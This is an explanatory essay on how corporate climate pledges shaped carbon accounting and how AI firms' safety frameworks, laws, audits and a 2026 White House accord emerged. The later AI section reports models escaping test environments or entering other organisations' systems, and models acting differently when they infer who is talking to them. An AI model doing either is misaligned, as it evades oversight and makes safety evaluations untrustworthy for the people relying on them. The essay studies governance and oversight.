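Suppose a manufacturer spends $10 million a year on steel and the standard factor is 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per dollar, so it reports 20,000 tonnes. If it switches to cleaner steel that costs 20% more, it spends $12 million and reports 24,000 tonnes, although real emissions have fallen. If it instead negotiates a 10% discount on the old steel, it reports 18,000 tonnes with no change in real emissions. The NewClimate Institute's researchers objected to the method because only lower spending can reduce reported emissions.

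The averages also change. A recent revision of the standard factors for transport changed the trend in the online marketplace eBay's Scope 3 emissions, and the company had to choose between using up-to-date assumptions and keeping its figures comparable with earlier years. A firm can also appear to be getting worse when it first measures its emissions honestly. Median Scope 3 emissions have risen among the 3,000 largest American listed companies, and Tonello thinks this may be partly because smaller firms are counting more categories and estimating them better.

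The international research institute IIASA estimates the combined leeway at roughly a factor of two in *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026). Accounting choices alone can make the same company look like a leader or a laggard. Few corporate targets for 2030 are much larger than a 50% cut, so the leeway is about as large as the promised reduction.

### The latest assessment of the pledges

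Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (November 2026) examined 1,957 of the world's largest listed companies. Of these, 1,246 had a net zero target, one more than the year before. Researchers compare what each company has published with seven minimum criteria, including interim targets, coverage of all emissions, openness about carbon credits and regular progress reports. About 78% of the companies with targets had a plan for carrying them out, up from 69%, but only 11%, or roughly 137 companies, met all seven criteria, up from 7% in 2025.

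These criteria concern what a company has written down. A company could meet them while its emissions rose, or fail them because it reported badly, even if it was cutting emissions quickly. IIASA's article therefore overstates what the criteria show when it describes the 7% as the pledges that demonstrate "genuine integrity".

The NewClimate Institute studies fewer companies in much more detail. Its researchers spend days on each firm's sustainability reports, its disclosures to CDP and outside analyses. *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) covers 20 multinationals in food, technology, fashion and car making, and rates none of their strategies as having "reasonable" or "high" integrity. H&M, Stellantis and Apple were among the few with a "moderate" rating. Twenty famous companies cannot represent two thousand, and the ratings involve judgement, but both exercises indicate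 that a headline target is a poor guide to what a company will do.

The Tracker's team also examined how the 50 largest companies had changed their targets. More had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024, and banks and oil and gas companies stood out. Any early goal can be quietly redefined, and some companies kept the words "net zero" while they relaxed a milestone, covered fewer emissions or began to call the commitment an aspiration.

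### Gaming and honest accounting

A company that buys cheap certificates is more like the car makers who used every permitted flexibility in the laboratory test than like Volkswagen, because it follows a published rule. If it reports both Scope 2 figures, as the rule requires, anyone can see the gap between them. The effect is gaming, but the people involved may well have acted in good faith. A sustainability manager who buys certificates may sincerely believe the seller's claim that the money builds wind farms. A retailer that uses the spend method for 5,000 suppliers probably has no better data.

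Outsiders usually have to infer a company's motives from its choices. It is reasonable to suspect deliberate gaming when a company advertises only the lower of its two emissions figures, moves its base year without showing the old and new results side by side, or keeps buying certificates from old plants after its own advisers have explained the problem. Some companies replaced doubtful certificates with sound ones when the rules gave them no reward for it, which is good evidence that others could have done the same.

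There is a serious case for certificates, because the location-based figure gives a company no credit for anything it buys. A firm that pays for a new wind farm reports the same emissions as an otherwise identical neighbour that doesn't. The figure also falls whenever the grid gets cleaner, even if the company has done nothing, so some market-based figure is worth having. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that more than 60 companies, including Apple, Amazon, General Motors and Patagonia, asked in April 2026 for parts of the stricter matching rules to be optional. John Powers of Schneider Electric, an energy equipment company, told ESG Today that the rules overlook the value of pooling demand "across a wider area to support a new renewable energy project". Few companies use enough electricity in one place to justify a wind farm, but ten companies spread over a continent might do so together.

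Some of these companies have an interest in the outcome because they would probably report higher emissions under the new rules without using any more power. *Scope 2 Revisions and Investor Impact* (2026), by the investment data firm MSCI, raises this possibility. But the argument about pooling is good for long contracts with plants that haven't been built yet. It doesn't apply to a certificate from a wind farm that has already paid off its loans.

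Malte Toetzke, one of the researchers behind the 16% estimate, offers a narrower defence of offsets. He still thinks credits can be an important investment in projects that are hard to finance any other way, according to his university, TUM (2024). He argues that if only those projects could issue credits, the price would rise and companies would have more reason to cut their own emissions. Firms that have budgeted for net zero at today's prices would have the most to lose.

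## Have climate pledges led to better carbon accounting?

By 2026 the two organisations behind most of the rules for corporate climate pledges were rewriting them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol sets out how companies count emissions, and the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) decides which targets to approve. Some of the new rules close loopholes that companies have used for years, but both organisations have so far backed away from the strictest proposals on electricity after companies objected.

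### How the SBTi changed its criteria

CDP, the United Nations Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and WWF founded the SBTi in 2015, according to Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard*. The World Resources Institute also develops the GHG Protocol with a business council, according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*. The institute is therefore involved in both the counting rules and the approval of targets.

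Until 2024 the SBTi mostly made its criteria stricter. It approved targets consistent with 2°C of warming until 2019, and from 2022 it required Scope 1 and 2 targets to be consistent with 1.5°C. Its first Corporate Net-Zero Standard, in 2021, required most companies to cut emissions by at least 90% before cancelling out the rest with removals. Companies kept joining anyway, and more than 11,000 now have targets under the scheme, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*.

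In April 2024 the SBTi's trustees announced plans to let companies use certificates, including carbon credits, towards their Scope 3 targets. A company could then have met much of such a target by buying offsets. In a protest letter, staff called on the chief executive and the board to resign. The chief executive stepped down that July, citing personal reasons. The same month, the SBTi published an evidence review that found various types of credit ineffective.

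The trustees adopted Version 2.0 of the standard in May 2026. In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, a review for the NewClimate Institute, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) confirm that companies still cannot use offsets to meet their targets. The table draws on their comparison and on SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026).

| Rule | Previous version | Version 2.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net zero target | Required | Optional | Looser |
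| Emissions that removals may cancel | At most 5–10% in most sectors | No maximum | Looser |
| Base year | A past year | The most recent year with full data | Tighter |
| Scope 2 emissions targets | Location-based or market-based | Location-based only | Tighter |
| Check on whether the company met its target | None | At the end of each five-year cycle | Tighter |

The new base year rule would stop a company from claiming a 17% cut on the day of its announcement by measuring from a year of unusually high emissions. The check at the end of the cycle is a larger change, because for eleven years the SBTi had approved targets without formally assessing whether companies met them. The check is still mild, since companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", and one that falls short can explain what prevented it from succeeding and set a new target.

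Hans and Mooldijk worry most about the number of options. Companies in the same industry can now win the same approval with targets that outsiders cannot compare, and some can leave out the emissions from customers using their products. The SBTi says this exclusion is tightly constrained and requires its approval. The old rules had a similar problem. Under them, the ultra-fast fashion company Shein received the same 1.5°C approval as H&M, whose strategy the reviewers consider substantially better.

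The SBTi also changed the formula that sets how fast companies must cut emissions. According to DGB Group, which sells carbon credits, the initiative found that the old formula produced "increasingly prohibitive reduction rates" for companies setting targets now. The SBTi maintains that only the calculation and the timing have changed, but a company that waited until 2026 can now cut more slowly than the old formula would have required.

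### What became of the targets for 2020

The lack of a final check mattered because many companies do not volunteer the result of a target. Jiang, Kim and Lu, three business-school researchers, examined 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets ending in 2020, using what the companies had reported to CDP. Their study appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025, and Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, give these results from the working paper:

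| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% |
| Missed | 88 | 8% |
| Dropped from view | 320 | 31% |

The researchers classed a target as having disappeared if they could find no outcome for it in 2020 or later, in some cases because the company had moved the date. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which promised in 2017 to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. By 2020 its financial statements no longer mentioned that target but included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

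Of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared, 117 had promised an absolute cut. The researchers could estimate outcomes only for these, and found that 63% would have missed. If the same rate applied to all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies would have missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported missing them. This is a rough guide, since the other companies may have done better or worse. The 633 reported successes also need some caution, because the accounting rules gave full credit for certificates and many firms' activity fell in 2020 during the pandemic.

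The failures received little public attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 2020 from 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 16 of those reports plainly said the company had failed. None of the 88 issued a press release about it. News articles covered three of the companies, all of which had already acknowledged the failure. The researchers found no news coverage of the targets that disappeared.

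They also found no significant reaction in share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. But announcing a new target attracted wide coverage and improved environmental ratings. General Motors and Ford invested in exhaust controls in the 1970s partly because they expected a penalty. A company with a climate target for 2020 had little reason to expect one, and so had little reason to pay to measure its progress more accurately.

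### Matching electricity by hour and place

The Protocol's 2015 guidance asks companies to match certificates "as close as possible" in time to the electricity they use. In practice this means the same year. A working group of about 45 experts spent two years on a replacement, which the Protocol put out for comment from October 2025 to January 2026. Large organisations would have to match certificates to their use hour by hour, and the certificates would have to come from plants that could deliver power to the place where the company used it.

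The factory from the earlier example uses 100,000 MWh a year, or about 11 MWh in an average hour. Suppose that its certificates come from a solar farm and that 30 of them carry a time stamp of noon to one o'clock on a sunny day. Only about 11 would count, because the factory could not carry the other 19 over to the night. If only 50,000 of its 80,000 certificates fall in hours when it was using power, its reported emissions rise from 8,000 to 20,000 tonnes:

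| | Annual matching | Hourly matching |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates bought (MWh) | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Certificates that count (MWh) | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Electricity counted at 0.4 tonnes per MWh | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Reported emissions (tonnes) | 8,000 | 20,000 |

The reported cut would shrink from 80% to 50%, although the factory had changed nothing.

A less well-known part of the proposal would raise the factory's figure again. At present a company can apply the grid's average emissions to any power that certificates do not cover. But that average includes clean power that other customers have already claimed, so two companies can take credit for the same wind farm. The proposal would replace it with the average emissions of unclaimed power or, where nobody publishes that, a figure for fossil fuels. If the unclaimed power on the factory's grid emits 0.6 tonnes per MWh, the factory's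 total becomes 30,000 tonnes. This change adds almost as much as hourly matching did, yet GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports moderate support for it and low support for hourly matching.

### Who backs hourly matching and who resists it

Supporters of counting only certificates from the hour when electricity is used argue that a company running at night on a coal-heavy grid should not be able to report zero emissions by buying solar certificates. They also expect the rule to make certificates for windless evenings scarce and expensive, which should pay for storage and for plants that run when solar farms cannot. Campaign groups made the case to the SBTi in a joint letter that ECOS (2026) published, urging it to reject companies' requests to weaken the rules "without scientific backing".

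Google's case supports the idea that climate pledges lead to better carbon accounting. In 2020 Google set a goal of running on carbon-free energy every hour by 2030, and it now tracks its supply with time-stamped certificates (Stauffer, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*, 2026). Other businesses joined a coalition for round-the-clock clean power in June 2026 (BusinessGreen, *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition*, 2026). Members can apply their hourly targets to part of their electricity use.

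Amazon, by contrast, is one of the more than 60 companies that asked for parts of the rules to be optional. Holder (2026), in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*, reports that Amazon matched all its energy use while its emissions rose and it expanded its AI capacity. Readers can therefore learn little about a company's total emissions from a claim that it matched its energy use. The matching may still have been genuine, because electricity certificates do not reduce emissions from delivery vans or the concrete in a new data centre.

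Opponents argue that the market-based figure records what a company buys, so when and where it uses the electricity doesn't matter. They also fear that stricter rules will drive buyers out of the market and leave renewable developers with less money. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an American professional association, asked the Protocol to protect established ways of buying renewable power and to consider the reporting burden. The concern about losing buyers, like the argument about pooling demand, is persuasive mainly for long contracts with new plants.

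Companies care whether new accounting rules raise their reported emissions, even if missing a target has no penalty, because they advertise "100% renewable" electricity to customers and because disclosure laws are turning voluntary figures into legal statements.

Nearly 1,100 responses reached the Protocol, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants and 13% from academics and non-profit organisations. A count of responses therefore reflects who had staff to write them more than the merits of the proposal. Academics and campaigners were split on hourly matching. Tim Mohin, the Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard", but respondents could want that without supporting this proposal. Some would rather limit claims to newer plants, which would more directly address claims on power from old dams that run all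 night anyway.

### The retreat on hourly matching

The SBTi's second draft of Version 2.0 would have phased in hourly matching for large electricity users from 2030. In March 2026, its staff told an expert group that the rule would become optional. According to the minutes (SBTi, 2026), staff based this decision on the volume of opposing feedback, and a review of the evidence would come later. When members asked whether the SBTi had considered a weaker threshold instead, staff said it had rejected one internally because so many companies opposed hourly matching.

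This is unusually direct evidence that the parties being measured shaped the metric. SBTi's *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) also cites missing data in many regions and possible harm to long-term contracts. SBTi's chief executive, David Kennedy, told Trellis that hourly matching is "probably a good thing" but that the evidence for it is thin. Hans and Mooldijk consider the science clear. Neither view justifies deciding the question by the number of objections.

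The requirements that survived are more useful than they may look. Large electricity users must publish the share of their use that they match by the hour, although their targets still depend on annual matching. Companies can also earn optional recognition starting at 50% hourly matching, which the factory in the example would just reach. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that these changes could force some of Britain's largest businesses to review their electricity contracts. Publishing a new metric before attaching a target to it gives companies time to correct errors and less reason to game it, but it may also leave them comfortable with the old metric.

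Version 2.0 generally limits certificates to plants no more than 15 years old and requires that the power could plausibly reach the buyer. Exceptions may weaken both rules. One expert warned that the proposed exceptions to the age limit could together exceed a company's total electricity use in a region.

The SBTi also made a rule for companies with fast-growing electricity demand, such as data-centre operators. Most companies may choose between cutting their Scope 2 emissions and raising their share of low-carbon electricity. But if an operator's use grows from 100,000 to 300,000 MWh while its low-carbon share rises from 50% to 80%, the rest of its electricity still grows from 50,000 to 60,000 MWh. Large companies whose demand grows by more than 20% a year must therefore set an emissions target. The SBTi calculates that target from the location-based figure but lets companies use certificates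 to show progress towards it. They cannot describe the result as an emissions cut unless the location-based figure falls.

The Protocol has not decided. On 14 July 2026, its standards board considered two theories, according to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). The first is that only new, local and hourly matched power leads to new supply. The second is that easy rules attract more money to renewables worldwide. In an informal poll, a large majority of members favoured developing a separate metric for each. The board left open whether companies would have to report both. If both were optional, the factory could publish the 8,000-tonne figure and omit the 20,000-tonne one.

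GHG Protocol had planned a second consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027. It now intends to publish a draft of a single standard with the International Organization for Standardization in the second quarter of 2027, and the standard would take effect in 2028. Mohin could not say whether the electricity rules would get another consultation of their own. Disputes over who controls the rules extend beyond electricity. Aronoff (2026), in *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?*, reports accusations of industry capture and secret working groups, and the resignation of two researchers.

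### What disclosure law took over

Lawmakers mostly borrowed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's metrics. The International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes company reporting rules that countries can adopt, issued a climate standard in 2023 that generally requires the Protocol's methods. For Scope 2, it requires the location-based figure along with information about electricity contracts, so a company that buys certificates cannot report zero as its only figure. The European Union's reporting standards require both location-based and market-based figures. California passed a law in 2023 that requires companies with revenue above $1 billion to report under the Protocol, with Scopes 1 and 2 due from 2026 and Scope 3 from 2027.

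Governments then cut back who must report:

- In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit the reporting law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which removed most of the firms it was originally going to cover.
- The US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its 2024 climate rules and has since formally proposed to rescind them, according to 3BL Media's *The SEC Steps Back From Climate Rules*.
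- Taiwan plans to delay some Scope 3 disclosures, though it is also tightening its oversight of environmental claims, as Eco-Business' *Taiwan to ease sustainability reporting burden, draft anti-greenwashing rules* reports.

In April 2025 Stefan Reichelstein, an accounting professor at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that the American retreat "may not matter all that much", because large firms would still have to report in California and elsewhere. That remains plausible for multinationals, but not for the European firms that the EU has exempted from reporting. The cuts mainly reduced the number of companies that must report and postponed the hardest category, and they left the rules for counting emissions largely unchanged.

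Legal force makes those rules harder to change. A board can change a voluntary standard by vote, but revising a rule that several governments have written into law takes much longer. Some respondents warned the Protocol that requiring more precise grid data could conflict with laws that accept broader averages.

### Which improvements the pledges caused

The basic metrics predate the pledges, but the pledges probably helped start the revision. The Protocol attributes it to new disclosure laws, the steep rise in net zero targets and research on how companies used the guidance. Some of that research also depended on the pledges, since Bjørn and colleagues studied companies with approved targets. Without targets, far fewer people would have cared about a certificate that lowered a reported figure.

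Most of the improvements in the SBTi's standard fix weaknesses that pledges had exposed. Several needed no new measurement, because companies could already have used a recent base year, the location-based figure and a check at the end of the target period. The SBTi did not require these until 2026, which suggests that the delay had more to do with what companies would accept than with limits on measurement.

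Hourly tracking is the clearest case of a climate pledge leading to better carbon accounting. Google set a goal that annual certificates could not measure, which gave it a reason to adopt hourly ones. It did so voluntarily, though, and few companies have followed. Other companies can probably keep using annual certificates until at least 2028 under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's present rules.

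## What did AI companies promise before the tests existed?

When AI companies began publishing safety commitments in September 2023, they had no unit of danger comparable to the tonnes of carbon dioxide used to measure emissions pledges. They promised to strengthen their safeguards once a model could help to cause a disaster, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but there was no agreed way to tell when a model had reached that point. European and American lawmakers have since built these documents into law. In September 2026 six companies also promised independent audits, again before there was an agreed standard for them.

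### How a safety framework works

A *frontier AI safety framework* is a document in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A simplified example about biological weapons shows the usual steps:

1. *A feared harm.* The company names an event it wants to prevent, such as terrorists killing thousands of people with an engineered virus.
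2. *A capability threshold.* It describes an ability that would make the event much more likely. Here, the model might give substantial help to somebody with only a basic science degree who is trying to make the virus.
3. *An evaluation.* Testers check how close the model is to the threshold. They might ask two groups of students to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the plans.
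4. *A safeguard.* The company lists the protections it will need by then, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model.
5. *A rule about pausing.* If the model reaches the threshold first, the company delays its release, or stops training it, until the protections are ready.

The central promise is an *if-then commitment*: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place, and must wait until it has them. People who disagree about whether AI will ever become that dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. The promise also requires little of a company on the day it signs, so it is easy to sign, much like the adaptation goal in the Paris Agreement.

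An if-then commitment needs two metrics, one for how dangerous the model is and another for how well the safeguards work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company should derive both from a *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. A company might accept at most one chance in 10,000 each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It would then have to show that filters blocking, say, 99% of dangerous requests keep the risk within that limit. Nobody can do this calculation with much confidence. Even the evaluation in the example is only a proxy, because producing a good plan on paper is much easier than building a working weapon.

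### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program was at level 1 and the chatbots of the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or that showed a limited ability to copy themselves and act without human help. Other companies and governments followed within eight months:

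| Date | Document | What it set out | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Safety levels, with stronger protections at each | Details of level 4 and above |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (beta) | Four risk areas, each rated from low to critical; no release above medium | Many of the tests, which OpenAI said it would build and improve |
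| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical capability levels" in four areas | Which safeguards each level required; DeepMind aimed to have the framework running by early 2025 |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | A promise by 16 companies to publish frameworks | Where the thresholds should be, and who would check them |

At a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, the companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues counted only twelve companies with published frameworks that December, so at least four of the sixteen still had not published one ten months after the deadline.

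Anthropic conceded that evaluating catastrophic risks was "fundamentally difficult". It left level 4 of its policy undefined but promised to define it before first training a level 3 model. The undefined level resembles a Tier III indicator in the Sustainable Development Goals, except that Anthropic would approve its own method, which the UN's custodian agencies could not do.

None of the early frameworks gave a numerical risk tolerance. Anthropic gave figures for the size of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not for how likely one would have to be before the company stopped.

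### Six measurement problems

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined the first version of Anthropic's policy as if it were a statistical instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the policy inferred it from test results and other signs and turned the answer into a level. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, asked whether the levels tracked the real risk, and whether different people would assign the same model to the same level. The paper identifies six neglected problems:

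1. *Groups of models.* Anthropic's definition concerned harm from a single model, but several models that each pass the tests could be dangerous in combination.
2. *Indirect causes.* Only devastation that a model "directly caused" counted. This left out cases such as an AI arms race that leads to a war.
3. *Levels without a top.* Biosafety levels stop at four. The AI levels had no upper limit, and Anthropic had yet to specify level 4 and those above it.
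4. *Unexplained numbers.* Anthropic did not justify its figures for deaths and damage. A company with a stake in the answer could argue for a higher figure and so win a lower rating.
5. *Red-teaming.* Testers who try to make a model misbehave find only the problems they think of, and real users may behave quite differently.
6. *Accountability.* The company classified its own models, and nobody outside could hold it responsible for rating one too low.

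Better tests would help mainly with red-teaming. Most of the other problems concern what Anthropic chose to count and who did the counting, which the company could have changed in 2023 without new science. Two weeks after Kasirzadeh's paper came out, Anthropic replaced the version of the policy she had studied, and it rewrote the policy again in 2026.

Concern about how groups of models behave could lead to a new kind of test. Kasirzadeh proposed simulators that would predict how several models act together, but warned that the simulations' results might not carry over to the real world and that nobody should rely on them alone.

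The objection about indirect causes is harder to act on. Kasirzadeh's examples include AI's energy use worsening climate change and misinformation slowly destroying trust in democratic institutions. A company cannot test before release whether its next model will do either, so a wider definition would bring the metric closer to what people fear but make it nearly impossible to apply. Kasirzadeh suggested simulating long chains of causes but conceded that the results would need heavy validation. The paper's alternative is precaution, meaning larger safety margins, longer testing and staged releases, with the burden of proof on the company. That seems more workable because it does not depend on a measure that nobody has.

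### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI, a French non-profit, published its most detailed grading of the frameworks in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored twelve companies on each one and published the quotation and reasoning behind every score.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had copied the best existing answer to every criterion, was 54%, three times the median.

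| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Missing science probably explains the low ceiling for analysis and evaluation, since even the industry's best answers combined fell well short. It does not explain the governance scores, because a company needs no new test to appoint a senior risk officer or give its internal auditors a role. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The Science Based Targets initiative was similarly slow to adopt checks on climate targets, even though those checks needed no new measurement.

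Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without checkable conditions, and wrote that they "may consider" a pause rather than committing to one. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so if one company became careless, the others could follow it without breaking their own rules. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions. Without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards.

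These percentages need some care. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier paper by SaferAI's own staff, and a company might reasonably reject some of them. Like the Net Zero Tracker with climate pledges, they graded whether commitments existed on paper, not how good they were or whether companies kept them, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The researchers thought that low scores might be natural in a young field, and that the frameworks worked better as tools for companies' internal use than for holding companies to account from outside.

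The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared two months later. It reports that twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025 and that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few governments were beginning to turn them into legal requirements.

### From company policy to law

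The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause widespread harm. A developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets set criteria, so the regulator has some influence over the framework's contents.

California left more to the companies. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and applies to developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty gives companies some reason to write vaguely, because it is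 easier to show that a company broke a promise to run a specific test by a specific date than a statement that it "may consider" additional measures.

The law changed two of the things that Kasirzadeh had criticised. It covers harm to which a model would "materially contribute", not only harm it directly causes, and it sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than Anthropic's original one, though the figures are still a political choice rather than the result of a calculation.

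New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 goes further by making developers publish a framework, update it every year and pay for an annual independent audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The coalition, a campaign group, contributed to the wording of the bill.

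The best argument for writing immature documents into law is that waiting can also do harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave people unprotected. California lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials the power to verify it. This resembles Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle of provisional goals, reports and revision, and it could work if the companies' reports contain enough information for officials to compare them. But a year after the law passed, California still had to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify*. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

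### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had promised frameworks in Seoul, did not sign the accord.

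*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including for risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team would check that the controls worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them again. A committee of independent board members would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

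The accord followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of their test environments or into other organisations' systems. The companies promised to prevent such access and to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of laws later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

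The accord's four layers contain neither a capability threshold nor a rule about pausing, the two parts of a safety framework that could force a company to hold back a model. They address governance, where SaferAI had found the widest gap between what companies did and what they could easily do. That makes the accord more useful than its brevity suggests, provided the audits are good. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors' task is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, a test that a weak control could pass.

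### Auditors without a standard

When the six companies signed, there was no agreed standard for rigorously auditing a frontier AI company, as Krywko had reported twelve days earlier in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Five weeks after the signing, Desai (2026), the head of the audit firm Schellman, pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord did not define who could carry out the assessments, what independence required or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as a firm auditing controls it helped to design. Schellman sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

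There were partial substitutes. The US government's standards institute, NIST, had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in 2023, but it does not specify how much evidence an auditor needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) came closer by proposing four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues considered the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company rather than a single system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. Since the accord does not name a level, a company could keep its promise with an audit at the lowest.

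The independence expected of evaluators was better defined than the methods they would use. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and practitioners set out conditions for independence in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, that no payment should depend on the findings, and that evaluators should keep full editorial control. The day before the signing, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies still either tested their own models or chose who tested them.

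Even a well-paid, independent auditor would face a technical difficulty that financial auditors do not. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that models answered AI company employees more cautiously and reasoned more critically. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, whereas a model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, which makes laboratory results harder to trust.

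Amodei suggested letting evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, agreed that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but warned that auditors would make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them.

### What the companies have done since

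The White House put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of following up. It began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the six companies agreed to the first dates for their promises, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

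| By the end of | Each company should |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to check the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee |

The dates are an improvement, since in the other cases deadlines did more than goals to get people working. But each company will write the standards that its auditor would check, and it is to hire that auditor a month before those standards are due.

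State governments may supply some of what is missing. California has passed a measure asking officials to convene working groups on audit standards, and another that creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Illinois already requires annual audits, so its first auditors may have to start before California's working groups agree on standards.

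The six companies' commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table before anyone had completed an audit.

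## Did the AI commitments improve the tests or distort them?

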